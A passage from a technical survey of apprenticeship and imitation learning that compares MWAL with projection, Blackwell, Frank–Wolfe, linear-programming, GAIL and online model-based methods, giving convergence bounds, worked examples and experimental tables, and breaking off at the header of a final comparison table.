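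Jonckheere and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for a wide class of methods that improve a policy gradually. Their proof requires a fixed reward, so it does not cover MWAL, which changes the reward after nearly every plan.

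## Other rules for choosing the reward weights

MWAL's planner works with any reward weights, so a designer can keep the planner and replace the multiplicative update. The alternatives differ in the weights they allow, the number of rounds they need and the kind of policy they return. Some later methods replace the planner as well.

### Weights that point at the expert

Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms and a variant by Syed share one idea. In each round they take a mixture of the policies found so far, with feature expectations $\bar\mu_t$, and subtract it from the expert:

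$$w_{t+1}=\mu_E-\bar\mu_t$$

A feature gets a positive weight if the mixture falls short of the expert on it, and a negative weight if the mixture is ahead. Only the direction of the list of weights matters to an exact planner, so we can scale the list to Euclidean length 1. The allowed lists are those of length at most 1, and each weight can have either sign. The planner finds a best response, the algorithm adds it to the mixture, and $\bar\mu_t$ moves towards $\mu_E$.

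The algorithms differ in the mixture they subtract.

| Algorithm | Mixture | Work to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | The closest to the expert among all mixtures of the policies so far | A quadratic program |
| Projection | The closest to the expert on the line through the previous mixture and the newest policy | One formula |
| Blackwell | The plain average of the policies so far | An average |

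Abbeel and Ng instead describe the max-margin rule as a search for the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the largest margin. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, solves the same problem. In the Arbital essay, Christiano therefore interprets the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the apprentice, while the planner looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's.

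The projection rule avoids the quadratic program. It moves the mixture towards the newest policy by a fraction $\alpha_t$:

$$\bar\mu_t=\bar\mu_{t-1}+\alpha_t\left(\mu(\pi_t)-\bar\mu_{t-1}\right),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{(\mu(\pi_t)-\bar\mu_{t-1})\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu_{t-1})}{\lVert\mu(\pi_t)-\bar\mu_{t-1}\rVert_2^2}$$

For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both of their algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations after a number of rounds of order

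$$\frac{k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

On their 128-by-128 grid the two converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead.

At the end, the designer can inspect the policies by hand, since at least one does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, and no more than $k+1$ need inspecting. Without this inspection, a final quadratic program finds the mixture closest to the expert. Syed counts this program among the main drawbacks of the projection algorithm. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy et al.) avoids it by adding one line that records the mixture as it forms: multiply all the old probabilities by $1-\alpha_t$ and give the newest policy $\alpha_t$. When $\mu_E$ is an estimate, $\alpha_t$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the implementation has to clip it.

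### Syed's Blackwell algorithm

Blackwell's approachability theorem concerns repeated games in which each payoff is a list of numbers and one player tries to steer the average list into a target set. Syed applies the theorem with the single point $\mu_E$ as the target. The resulting algorithm returns each policy with probability $1/T$, as MWAL does, and its proof is only a few lines long.

Let $d_t$ be the Euclidean distance between $\bar\mu_t$ and $\mu_E$. Expanding the square of the new average gives

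$$t^2d_t^2-(t-1)^2d_{t-1}^2\le -2(t-1)\,w_t\cdot(\mu(\pi_t)-\mu_E)+\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The planner's policy is a best response to $w_t$, so it earns at least as much as the expert under those weights, and the first term on the right is never positive. We can drop it. Adding up the rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves $T^2d_T^2\le Tk/(1-\gamma)^2$, or

$$d_T\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}}$$

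The number of rounds is therefore of order $k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$, without Abbeel and Ng's logarithm.

Blackwell's rule and MWAL's both compute the weights using only each feature's gap summed over the rounds so far. Blackwell's weights are proportional to minus that sum, while MWAL's are proportional to the exponential of minus a constant times the sum.

### Where the factor of k comes from

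MWAL needs on the order of $\ln k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds. The exponential changes $k$ into $\ln k$ because the two methods measure size differently.

A regret bound for mirror descent grows with the distance from the starting weights to the best weights in hindsight and with the size of the payoff list. With Euclidean distance, the weights are never more than 1 from the origin, but a list of $k$ payoffs, each between −1 and 1, can have length $\sqrt{k}$. The average regret is then of order $\sqrt{k/T}$. With relative entropy, the starting distance is at most $\ln k$, and the size of a payoff list is its largest absolute entry, which is at most 1 for any number of features. The average regret is then of order $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$.

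MWAL chooses weightings from the simplex, which has a corner for each feature and extends no further. The Euclidean ball also contains weightings that add up many small gaps. With 10,000 features, it allows a weight of 0.01 on every one. If the apprentice is 0.1 behind on every feature, its loss under this weighting is 10, but its loss is at most 0.1 under any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights satisfy this limit on the sum, so their algorithm spends rounds on errors that cannot matter. If the true weights could be 0.01 on every feature, the Euclidean guarantee would still hold unchanged, while MWAL's would weaken by a factor of 100.

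Restricting the weights to the simplex does not by itself remove the $\sqrt{k}$ from the standard bound for gradient descent with Euclidean projection, because the Euclidean norm of the payoff vector is as large as before. Entropy also works for two-sided matching if the negative of every feature is added, which gives $2k$ features and a bound containing $\ln 2k$.

The saving is large only when there are many features. The next table gives the number of rounds that guarantees a per-step error of 0.1 when features lie between −1 and 1. Blackwell's bound is $4k/0.1^2$ rounds in this case.

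| Features | Blackwell | MWAL's own step size | MWAL with $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 7,552 | 1,843 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 15,103 | 3,685 |
| 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 30,206 | 7,369 |

With ten features, Blackwell's bound is better than the bound for MWAL's published step size. It also limits the Euclidean distance to the expert, which is a stronger requirement.

### Why matching the expert prevents improvement

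If $\mu(\psi)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, then $|V(\psi)-V(\pi_E)|\le\varepsilon$ for every allowed weighting. This bound is two-sided, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but also, as Syed and Schapire put it, "almost as badly".

For example, with the original three roads, suppose the projection algorithm starts with road A, which is 0.4 ahead of the expert on speed and 0.2 behind on safety. The weights become −0.4 for speed and +0.2 for safety, and the planner picks road B. The closest point on the line between A and B is the even mixture, which beats the expert by 0.1 on both features. MWAL would settle on this mixture. The projection algorithm instead sets both weights to −0.1, which penalises both speed and safety. The expert's road is now the best response, and the next projection puts all the probability on it.

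Under Blackwell's rule, the learner also takes A in the first round, B in the second, and the expert's road from the third round on. After 100 rounds, its mixture is ahead by only 0.002 on each feature.

This happens because of the target point, not the Euclidean distance. Blackwell's theorem also allows a larger target, such as the set of all points at least as high as the expert on every feature. Each weight is then the apprentice's shortfall on that feature, or zero if there is none, and the same proof gives the same number of rounds. In the roads example, however, the even mixture has no shortfall, so all the weights are zero and any policy may come next. This rule guarantees a tie with the expert but does not push the apprentice toward the game value $v^*$. MWAL's weights always sum to one, so its planner keeps improving the features where the apprentice's lead is smallest.

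### Projection as a Frank–Wolfe method

The feature expectations of all mixed policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. Matching the expert means finding the point of this polytope closest to $\mu_E$, or equivalently minimising

$$h(x)=\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu_E\rVert_2^2$$

The polytope can have $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, so projecting onto it directly is impractical. Frank and Wolfe's 1956 method instead replaces $h$ with its linear approximation at each step, finds the corner where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. The gradient of $h$ is $x-\mu_E$, so this corner is the best response to the weights $\mu_E-x$. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe method with the best step length along each line. Blackwell's rule is the same method with a step length of $1/t$.

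Known results for Frank–Wolfe then remove the extra logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. They also explain why the method slows near the end. An expert that is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary of the polytope. As the mixture approaches such a point, the steps tend to zigzag between corners, and a bad policy from an early round loses its probability only gradually.

Zahavy and colleagues therefore add away steps. In each round the algorithm also finds the policy in its current mixture that scores worst under the current weights. It compares moving towards the new best response with moving away from this bad policy, and takes whichever direction reduces $h$ more steeply. An away step can remove a policy from the mixture entirely. The error then shrinks geometrically:

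$$h(x_t)\le h(x_1)\,e^{-\rho t},\qquad \rho=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2C^2}{8k}$$

The number of rounds grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The constant $C$ is the polytope's facial distance, the shortest distance between a face and any mixture of the corners outside that face.

This result requires the weights to range over the Euclidean ball, so that the objective is a distance whose square is smooth and evenly curved. The feature expectations must form a polytope, as they do when states and actions are finite, and both they and the planner must be exact. MWAL's objective, the smallest gap, has a kink wherever two features tie for smallest and is linear elsewhere, so the theorem does not apply to it.

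The rate also omits a constant that may be very large, because the theorem allows $C$ to be tiny. The guarantee is conservative even for the three roads. In per-step units, their polytope is a triangle with $C\approx0.14$ and a longest side of 0.85. If we use these lengths and start from road A, the bounds are as follows.

| Distance to the expert | Rounds, ordinary Frank–Wolfe | Rounds, with away steps |
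|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 287 | 863 |
| 0.01 | 28,799 | 2,190 |

The away-step bound is worse for a rough answer but better for a precise one. The projection algorithm reaches the expert's road exactly after two best responses.

Away steps clearly reduced the error faster than ordinary Frank–Wolfe in experiments on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, each repeated ten times. The planner was Q-learning, which learns from simulated experience, so the best responses were approximate. Zahavy and colleagues did not include MWAL in the comparison.

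They do argue that methods like MWAL cannot do better than order $1/\varepsilon^2$, because those methods rely on a no-regret algorithm. This limit applies to what the proof can guarantee. Average regret against arbitrary payoffs cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a proof that uses only the no-regret property cannot give a better rate. Individual runs of MWAL can be faster, as the two-round optimum on the roads illustrates.

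The faster rate also doesn't contradict Klein and Young's lower bound. That bound stops growing at roughly $\sqrt{k}$ requests, and the away-step guarantee is already larger because of its factor of $k/C^2$.

### Solving the game with one linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program of 2008 dispenses with rounds. Since the worst weighting can always put everything on one feature, the program needs one constraint per feature and no reward weights. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure $x$ and a number $y$, the apprentice's guaranteed lead:

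$$\max_{x,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\le\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s)\,x(s,a)-\mu_{E,i}\;\text{ for every feature } i$$

The entries of $x$ must also be non-negative and satisfy the balance equations. At the optimum, $y$ equals the game value $v^*$, and $x$ gives a single stationary policy, so there is no mixture of policies to convert. The reward weights are the dual variables of the feature constraints, which are non-negative and sum to one.

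Syed timed how long both methods took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value, using grids divided into square regions with one feature per region. Each time is an average over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Grid | Features | MWAL (seconds) | Linear program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.43 | 1.46 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.37 | 8.62 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.71 | 11.14 |
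| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.93 | 588.60 |

The linear program was three to seven times faster than MWAL with 64 features and about 200 times faster with 2,304. Much of the latter difference may come from MWAL's implementation. Going from 64 to 2,304 features multiplies $\ln k$ by less than two, but MWAL's running time grew 38-fold, as we would expect if its implementation evaluated each feature separately in every round instead of counting state visits once. The linear program was also slightly faster with 2,304 features than with 256 on the same grid, and Syed suggests that extra constraints often make linear programs easier to solve.

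The program's main requirement is an explicit table of transition probabilities. It also needs a variable for every state and action, or 262,144 of them on the largest grid. MWAL needs neither, because its planner can be any reinforcement learning method, including one that learns from a simulator. The timing tests used optimal experts, but in the driving experiments, MWAL's policies were better when the expert was mediocre.

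### Replacing the planner with gradient steps

An environment with camera images for states is too large for the linear program, and planning from scratch in every round may cost too much. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, keep the game and change how the policy player moves. They write the objective in terms of costs, which are negative rewards:

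$$\min_\pi\,\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\,\left[\eta_c(\pi)-\eta_c(\pi_E)\right]$$

Here $\eta_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under cost function $c$. The set $\mathcal C$ determines the problem. If $\mathcal C$ consists of weighted sums of features with weights in the Euclidean ball, the objective is Abbeel and Ng's distance. If the weights are instead non-negative and sum to one, the problem is Syed and Schapire's game.

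The policy is a neural network. In each round the program runs the current policy, finds the cost function in $\mathcal C$ under which it does worst relative to the expert, and changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce that cost. This reverses the roles in MWAL, since the weight player now gives a best response and the policy player moves gradually.

The simplest version estimates the gradient from sampled runs, and those estimates are very noisy. A second version limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step and picks the step that does best under whichever cost function is worst after the change. This matters when two features are tied for worst. On the roads, for example, a step chosen only to improve safety would soon make speed the worst feature.

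Ho and colleagues trained policies on observations with more than 600 continuous features. But their method has a weaker guarantee, because gradient steps on a neural network may stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the policy helps but a very different policy would do better.

### Learning the reward function as well

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, also replaces the list of features. Its weight player is a classifier $D(s,a)$, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the apprentice and not the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several agents, gives the game as

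$$\min_\pi\,\max_D\; E_\pi[\ln D(s,a)]+E_{\pi_E}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

The last term rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that reward.

Each round of training first updates the classifier on labelled examples from the expert and the policy, then improves the policy by reinforcement learning. The reward is higher for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

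Suppose a state-action pair makes up 30% of the apprentice's experience and 10% of the expert's. The best classifier gives it $D=0.3/(0.3+0.1)=0.75$, so the reward $-\ln D$ is 0.29. For a pair with the percentages reversed, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The policy therefore shifts towards what the expert does more often than the apprentice. Once the frequencies match, $D$ is 1/2 for every pair and the reward no longer favours any action.

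This is the same kind of game as in MWAL, but with a much richer set of rewards. A classifier that can detect any difference also penalises improvements, as the matching rules do. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) adds that such methods depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and may force a trajectory that does not suit the current state.

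This saves computing time. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) describes the usual alternative as a nested loop that runs reinforcement learning to convergence every time the cost function changes. MWAL has this structure too. GAIL updates the policy without waiting for convergence, but it loses the guarantee that comes with best responses. Junca and Leiva point out that GAIL's game is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, which limits what anyone can prove about it.

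Robotics researchers often add an ordinary reward to the classifier's. In *Manipulate as Human* (2025), a robot arm learns how to use tools by imitating people in video clips. Its total reward is the sum of a task reward and a classifier-based reward for human-like motion. The task reward trains the arm to do more than imitate.

Other methods stay closer to MWAL. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) shows that if one player uses any no-regret algorithm and the other plays best responses, they approach a solution of the game. One of the paper's methods gives a reward of +1 to expert behaviour and −1/n to behaviour from each of the apprentice's $n$ past rounds, then trains a policy on these rewards. If we treat every state-action pair as a feature, the rewards are the expert's frequencies minus the apprentice's average frequencies, which is Blackwell's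 rule.

Junca and Leiva (2025) update both players with small mirror descent steps and penalise cost functions that differ from the designer's initial guess. Because their policy player chooses occupancy measures instead of network parameters, the game is convex and they can prove convergence.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that gradually updates the policy instead of the reward weights. An opponent picks a value function, which scores each action by the total reward that follows it, and the policy player responds by mirror ascent. The number of updates grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, whereas MWAL's grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The algorithm has to query the expert for actions in states that the apprentice reaches, so recordings alone are not enough.

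### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Next reward weights | Allowed weights | Order of rounds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWAL | Exponential in minus the summed gaps | Non-negative, sum to one | $\ln k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ | Even lottery |
| Projection | Expert minus current mixture | Euclidean length at most 1 | $k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ | Uneven lottery |
| Blackwell | Expert minus plain average | Euclidean length at most 1 | $k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ | Even lottery |
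| Away steps | Expert minus current mixture | Euclidean length at most 1 | $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(C(1-\gamma))^2$ | Uneven lottery |
| Linear program | None | Non-negative, sum to one | One solve | One stationary policy |
| GAIL | Gradient step on a classifier | Any function the network can represent | No general bound | One neural network policy |

The choice of rule depends most on what the designer knows about the features. If the signs are known, MWAL and the linear program can beat the expert, while the matching rules lose this advantage and gain nothing in return. The linear program is the fastest way to compute the game value if the transition table fits in memory. MWAL is worth the extra time when the expert is mediocre, and it is the natural choice when the environment is available only through a simulator or a specialised planner.

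If none of the signs are known, no rule can guarantee more than matching the expert. Blackwell's rule is then the simplest, and it is competitive when there are few features. When there are hundreds, MWAL needs far fewer rounds, provided the negative of every feature is added.

Away steps are worthwhile only when the designer needs a very close match and knows the expert's feature expectations just as precisely. Recordings rarely provide that precision. For ten features between −1 and 1, estimating every per-step average within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 119,830 trajectories by the recording formula. Computing the closest mixture to three more decimal places would only fit the errors in the recordings more closely.

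GAIL and related methods suit tasks such as moving like a person, where nobody can write down a short list of features. When such a list does exist, a learned classifier does not use what the designer knows about the features, and the apprentice loses both the guarantee and the chance to improve on a poor expert.

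## When the environment must be learned too

MWAL plans a best response in every round, which requires the transition function or a simulator. An apprentice with neither must learn how the environment behaves from the expert's recordings, its own experience, or both. This learning adds errors that are often much larger than the error the weight update controls.

### Learning the transitions from the expert alone

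Syed and Schapire sketched a remedy in 2007 that uses only recordings, which must now include the expert's actions as well as the states.

1. For each state-action pair, use the observed frequencies of the next states as the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Let $Z$ be the set of pairs that the expert visited most often.
3. Keep the estimates for pairs in $Z$, and send every other pair to an invented "dead state".
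4. Run MWAL on the resulting model.

The model is meant to be pessimistic, so the dead state must be at least as bad as anything in the real environment. It meets this requirement under all allowed weights because it is inescapable and every feature there has its lowest value, −1.

The estimates are accurate on $Z$ and the expert rarely leaves $Z$, so the expert's value in the model is close to its true value. The apprentice's true value is at least roughly its value in the model, because leaving $Z$ is never worse than entering the dead state. An apprentice that matches the expert in the model therefore nearly matches it in reality.

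To add an error of only order $\varepsilon$, a pair needs on the order of $\frac{|S|^2}{4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S|^3|A|}{\varepsilon}$ visits to enter $Z$, and the number of recordings must be at least of order

$$\frac{|S|^3|A|}{8\varepsilon^3}\ln\frac{|S|^3|A|}{\delta\varepsilon}+|S||A|\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}$$

A rough count explains the cubes. There are $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, so the expert leaves $Z$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if each excluded pair is visited with probability at most about $\varepsilon/(|S||A|)$. Seeing a pair with that probability $|S|^2/\varepsilon^2$ times takes about $|S|^3|A|/\varepsilon^3$ recordings.

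With 100 states, four actions, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 9.1 million recordings and a threshold of about 38,000 visits. With known transitions, 1,199 recordings were enough to estimate ten features with an error of 1. The bound is so large partly because it treats every state-action pair as a separate problem, whereas in a driving simulator, moving left has much the same effect in thousands of states.

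The dead state also makes the apprentice conservative. Suppose the expert in the original three-road example always takes the third road. Roads A and B then lead to the dead state in the model, so the apprentice copies the expert and misses the lead of 0.1 that the even mixture would have given it. The $v^*$ in the guarantee must therefore be the game value of the pessimistic model, which is 0 here. Likewise, recordings of an expert who always drives slowly contain almost no data on what happens at medium speed. MWAL could not have learned to drive faster than the bad expert in the 2007 experiment from that expert's recordings alone.

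### Exploring with small policy steps

An apprentice that can act in the environment can learn what happens when it takes actions the expert didn't. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) gave an algorithm, OAL, that learns this way and makes a small change to the policy at each step instead of computing a best response. They measure how well the apprentice performs while it is learning, which matters for a car that learns on real roads.

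Their setting has episodes of $H$ steps and uses costs instead of rewards. The weight player sets a separate cost between 0 and 1 for every combination of step, state and action. Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. OAL does the following in each of $K$ episodes.

1. Follow the current policy for one episode.
2. Estimate $Q_h(s,a)$, the total cost from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$, using the transition frequencies seen so far. Subtract a bonus from the cost of each pair. The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to the pair at that step.
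3. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta_\pi Q_h(s,a)}$ and normalise.
4. Add $\eta_c\,(\hat d^{\,k}_h(s,a)-\hat d^{\,E}_h(s,a))$ to each cost, then trim the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The bonus lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so the apprentice tries them. This optimism concerns the environment and is separate from the optimistic updates that count the last payoff twice. In step 4, $\hat d^{\,k}$ comes from the estimated model and $\hat d^{\,E}$ from the recordings. If the apprentice takes an action 30% of the time and the expert 10%, a step size of 0.05 raises that action's cost by 0.01.

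MWAL applies the exponential update to the reward weights, whereas OAL applies it to the action probabilities and updates the costs additively. Both of OAL's updates are mirror descent steps, with relative entropy as the distance for the policy and Euclidean distance for the costs. Shani and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because it lets each cost be updated independently.

Avoiding a full plan in each round saves little computing time in the analysed version, which has a table of states and a fixed horizon. Evaluating a policy there takes one backward pass through the steps, and finding an optimal policy takes a pass of the same length. The saving is large when the policy is a neural network and each best response would require a complete training run.

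### How the regret splits

Shani and colleagues define the apprentice's regret as its total excess cost over the expert under the worst fixed cost function:

$$\text{Reg}_{AL}(K)=\max_c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle c,\,d^{\,k}-d^{\,E}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of each cost times the corresponding probability. Let $\Delta=\max_c|\langle c,d^{\,E}-\hat d^{\,E}\rangle|$ be the largest error the recordings can cause in the expert's cost. The regret bound follows in four steps.

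1. Replace the expert with the recordings. For any $c$, this changes the sum by at most $K\Delta$.
2. Replace the fixed $c$ with the costs $c^k$ that the weight player chose. By the definition of the weight player's regret, $\sum_k\langle c,d^{\,k}-\hat d^{\,E}\rangle\le\sum_k\langle c^k,d^{\,k}-\hat d^{\,E}\rangle+\text{Reg}_c$.
3. Compare the policies with the expert's policy, which is one of the fixed policies that the policy player could have used throughout. Therefore $\sum_k\langle c^k,d^{\,k}\rangle\le\sum_k\langle c^k,d^{\,E}\rangle+\text{Reg}_\pi$.
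4. What remains is $\sum_k\langle c^k,d^{\,E}-\hat d^{\,E}\rangle$, which is at most $K\Delta$.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{Reg}_{AL}(K)\le\text{Reg}_\pi+\text{Reg}_c+2K\Delta$$

The expert-data error counts twice, as it did for MWAL. In MWAL the policy regret is never positive, because the planner plays best responses.

The proof works for any convex set of costs, including those given by MWAL's non-negative weights. We can then compare the policies in step 3 with the optimal mixed policy instead of the expert. This improves the bound by $Kv^*$, where $v^*$ is the game value in the real environment. Exploration can therefore recover the advantage over the expert that was lost by using the dead state. With OAL's set of costs, the learner has no such advantage to gain. The visit probabilities at each step sum to one, so a policy that visits one state-action pair less often than the expert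 must visit another more often, and the weight player can assign a high cost to that pair.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the final bound is

$$\text{Reg}_{AL}(K)\le\sqrt{H^4|S|^2|A|K}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3|S||A|K^2}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of recordings. The policy regret and the weight regret are each at most of the size of the first term. After division by $K$, the first term shrinks as the apprentice gains experience, while the second depends only on the recordings. Shani and colleagues point out that the first term has the same $\sqrt{K}$ rate as ordinary reinforcement learning with a single known cost.

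### Tests of exploration

It's not obvious that an apprentice should explore when its goal is to follow an expert. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that it doesn't need to when the learner observes the true rewards. According to Shani and colleagues, that result requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ expert trajectories, enough to estimate the transitions wherever the expert goes.

One experiment compared OAL with and without the exploration bonus on a chain of 32 steps with two states. The expert always tries to stay in the first state, and once the apprentice falls into the second it cannot return. Over 10,000 episodes, OAL had lower regret with the bonus for every number of recordings tested, even when it used the recordings to initialise the transition model. This initialisation helped little when attempts to stay in the first state often failed by chance, because few recordings showed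 the later steps of the chain.

A second test compared OAL with behavioural cloning, which directly learns the expert's action in each state. Each episode began in one of 50 states, and the cloned policy acted at random in starting states missing from the recordings. OAL, initialised with the cloned policy, had much lower regret when recordings were scarce. The difference almost disappeared once the recordings covered most starting states.

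Shani and colleagues also built neural-network versions and tested them on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten expert trajectories and five runs per method. One version learned a linear cost and the other a neural-network cost. Both outperformed GAIL, and the linear version did almost as well as the neural one. Changing the policy optimiser significantly affected all three methods. The paper reports learning curves but no table of final scores. GAIL's original experiments used more data on the hardest robot, a humanoid.

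### When less randomness means less data

The bounds for OAL assume the worst amount of randomness. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) proves "second-order" bounds, which get smaller as the variance of the total reward falls. The paper assumes that the total reward of any trajectory is between 0 and 1, and that the learner's sets of candidate rewards, transition functions and policies contain the true reward, the true transitions and an optimal policy.

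Their algorithm, MB-AIL, returns to full planning. In each episode it keeps all the candidate transition functions that explain the apprentice's experience nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the pair of policy and candidate with the highest predicted reward. The weight player uses follow-the-regularised-leader, which gives MWAL's exponential rule if the regulariser is entropy. Its loss is the apprentice's total reward in the latest episode minus the expert's average total in the recordings. As in MWAL, the output is a mixed policy that chooses one of all the policies uniformly at random.

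Let $N_R$ and $N_P$ be the effective numbers of candidate rewards and transition functions. Let $d_E$ be the eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many observations can each reveal something that the earlier ones did not. Write $C=d_E\ln N_P+\ln N_R$. Leaving out constants and other logarithms, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2C}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{C}{\varepsilon},\qquad m\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln N_R}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ln N_R}{\varepsilon}$$

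Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy and any candidate reward, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance for the expert under any candidate reward. Neither formula grows more than logarithmically with episode length.

Li and colleagues also prove that every imitation algorithm needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ recordings on some problems, so the dependence on $\varepsilon$ cannot improve in general. Their lower bound on interaction is weaker because the term that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ contains a factor of $e^{-m}$, which is about $2\times10^{-9}$ with 20 recordings.

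In the experiments, each method had 64 expert trajectories, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

OPT-AIL, an earlier method, also learns its reward by online optimisation but does not model the transitions. MB-AIL needed about 60,000 to 120,000 steps of interaction to reach its best performance, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from modelling the transitions, although the two methods also differ in other details.

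A test of network sizes suggests the same conclusion. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score from 4,170 to 4,110, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705.

### Faster rates for a different goal

Two 2026 papers prove that some errors shrink as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Neither result implies that the apprentice's shortfall in value, which MWAL's guarantee bounds, shrinks that fast.

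*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, assumes a known environment, a reward that is linear in known features, and a policy player who earns a bonus for acting randomly. It also requires that any change in the weights alters the optimal behaviour. With enough recordings, the squared error in the estimated weights is at most of order $d_*/m$, where $d_*$ is an effective number of features. The relative entropy between the expert's trajectories and the apprentice's shrinks at the same rate, down to a floor set by how well the best allowed reward can explain the expert. A lower bound shows that the rate for the weights is the best possible when transitions are deterministic and the reward model is correct.

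These results describe the weights that exactly minimise the training loss, so they hold whichever update finds those weights. The paper suggests projected gradient descent for the weight player, whose total regret then grows as $\sqrt{K}$. Since the environment is known, the learner doesn't need to interact with it. The paper reports no experiments.

The faster rate applies to relative entropy, which is a squared quantity. With four times as many recordings, its bound falls to a quarter, but the general bound on the shortfall in value only halves. For rewards in the assumed class, the paper's direct bound on that shortfall is $2\Delta$ plus a term for the randomness bonus, and $\Delta$ still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

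In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues obtained a fast rate for an unknown environment and an expert who may act randomly. They add two penalties to the game. One, with strength $\tau$, is the relative entropy from the apprentice's policy to a reference policy. The other, with strength $\alpha$, penalises the square of the learned reward on the pairs the expert and the apprentice visit. They also assume that the set of value functions can represent the result of looking one step ahead under any allowed reward.

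The weight player uses mirror descent with a distance that depends on the data:

$$r_{k+1}=\arg\min_r\left\{\langle\hat g_k,r\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{4}\lVert r-r_k\rVert_k^2\right\}$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the gradient of the latest loss. The squared distance adds up the squared changes in reward over all the apprentice's visits so far, and includes the expert's recordings with a weight that grows in proportion to $k$. The same change in reward therefore adds more to the distance as data accumulate, and the steps shrink roughly as $1/k$, whereas MWAL's step size stays fixed. Because the penalty makes the loss curved, these shrinking steps make the optimisation error grow with $\ln K$ instead of $\sqrt K$. For 10,000 episodes, $\ln K$ is about 9 and $\sqrt K$ is 100.

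For fixed penalties, the gap between the two players in the penalised game is of order $1/K+1/m$. To see what this means for the original goal, we have to remove the penalties. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the reward penalty is at most $\alpha H/2$. If $D_E$ is the relative entropy from the expert's policy to the reference policy, added up over an episode, then

$$\text{shortfall in value}\le\text{gap in the penalised game}+\frac{\alpha H}{2}+\tau D_E$$

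With ten steps, four actions and a uniform reference policy, keeping each of the last two terms below 0.1 requires $\alpha=0.02$ and $\tau\approx0.007$. But the number of recordings needed grows as $1/\alpha$, and the interaction needed for planning grows as $1/\tau$. If the designer shrinks both penalties in proportion to the target error, reducing that error tenfold again takes a hundred times as much data. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that their rates do not carry over directly to the game without penalties, and their main text has no experiments.

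The next table leaves out constants, logarithms and, for the last three rows, the size of the reward and model classes.

| Work | Weight player's update | Recordings | Episodes of interaction | Error that the bound covers |
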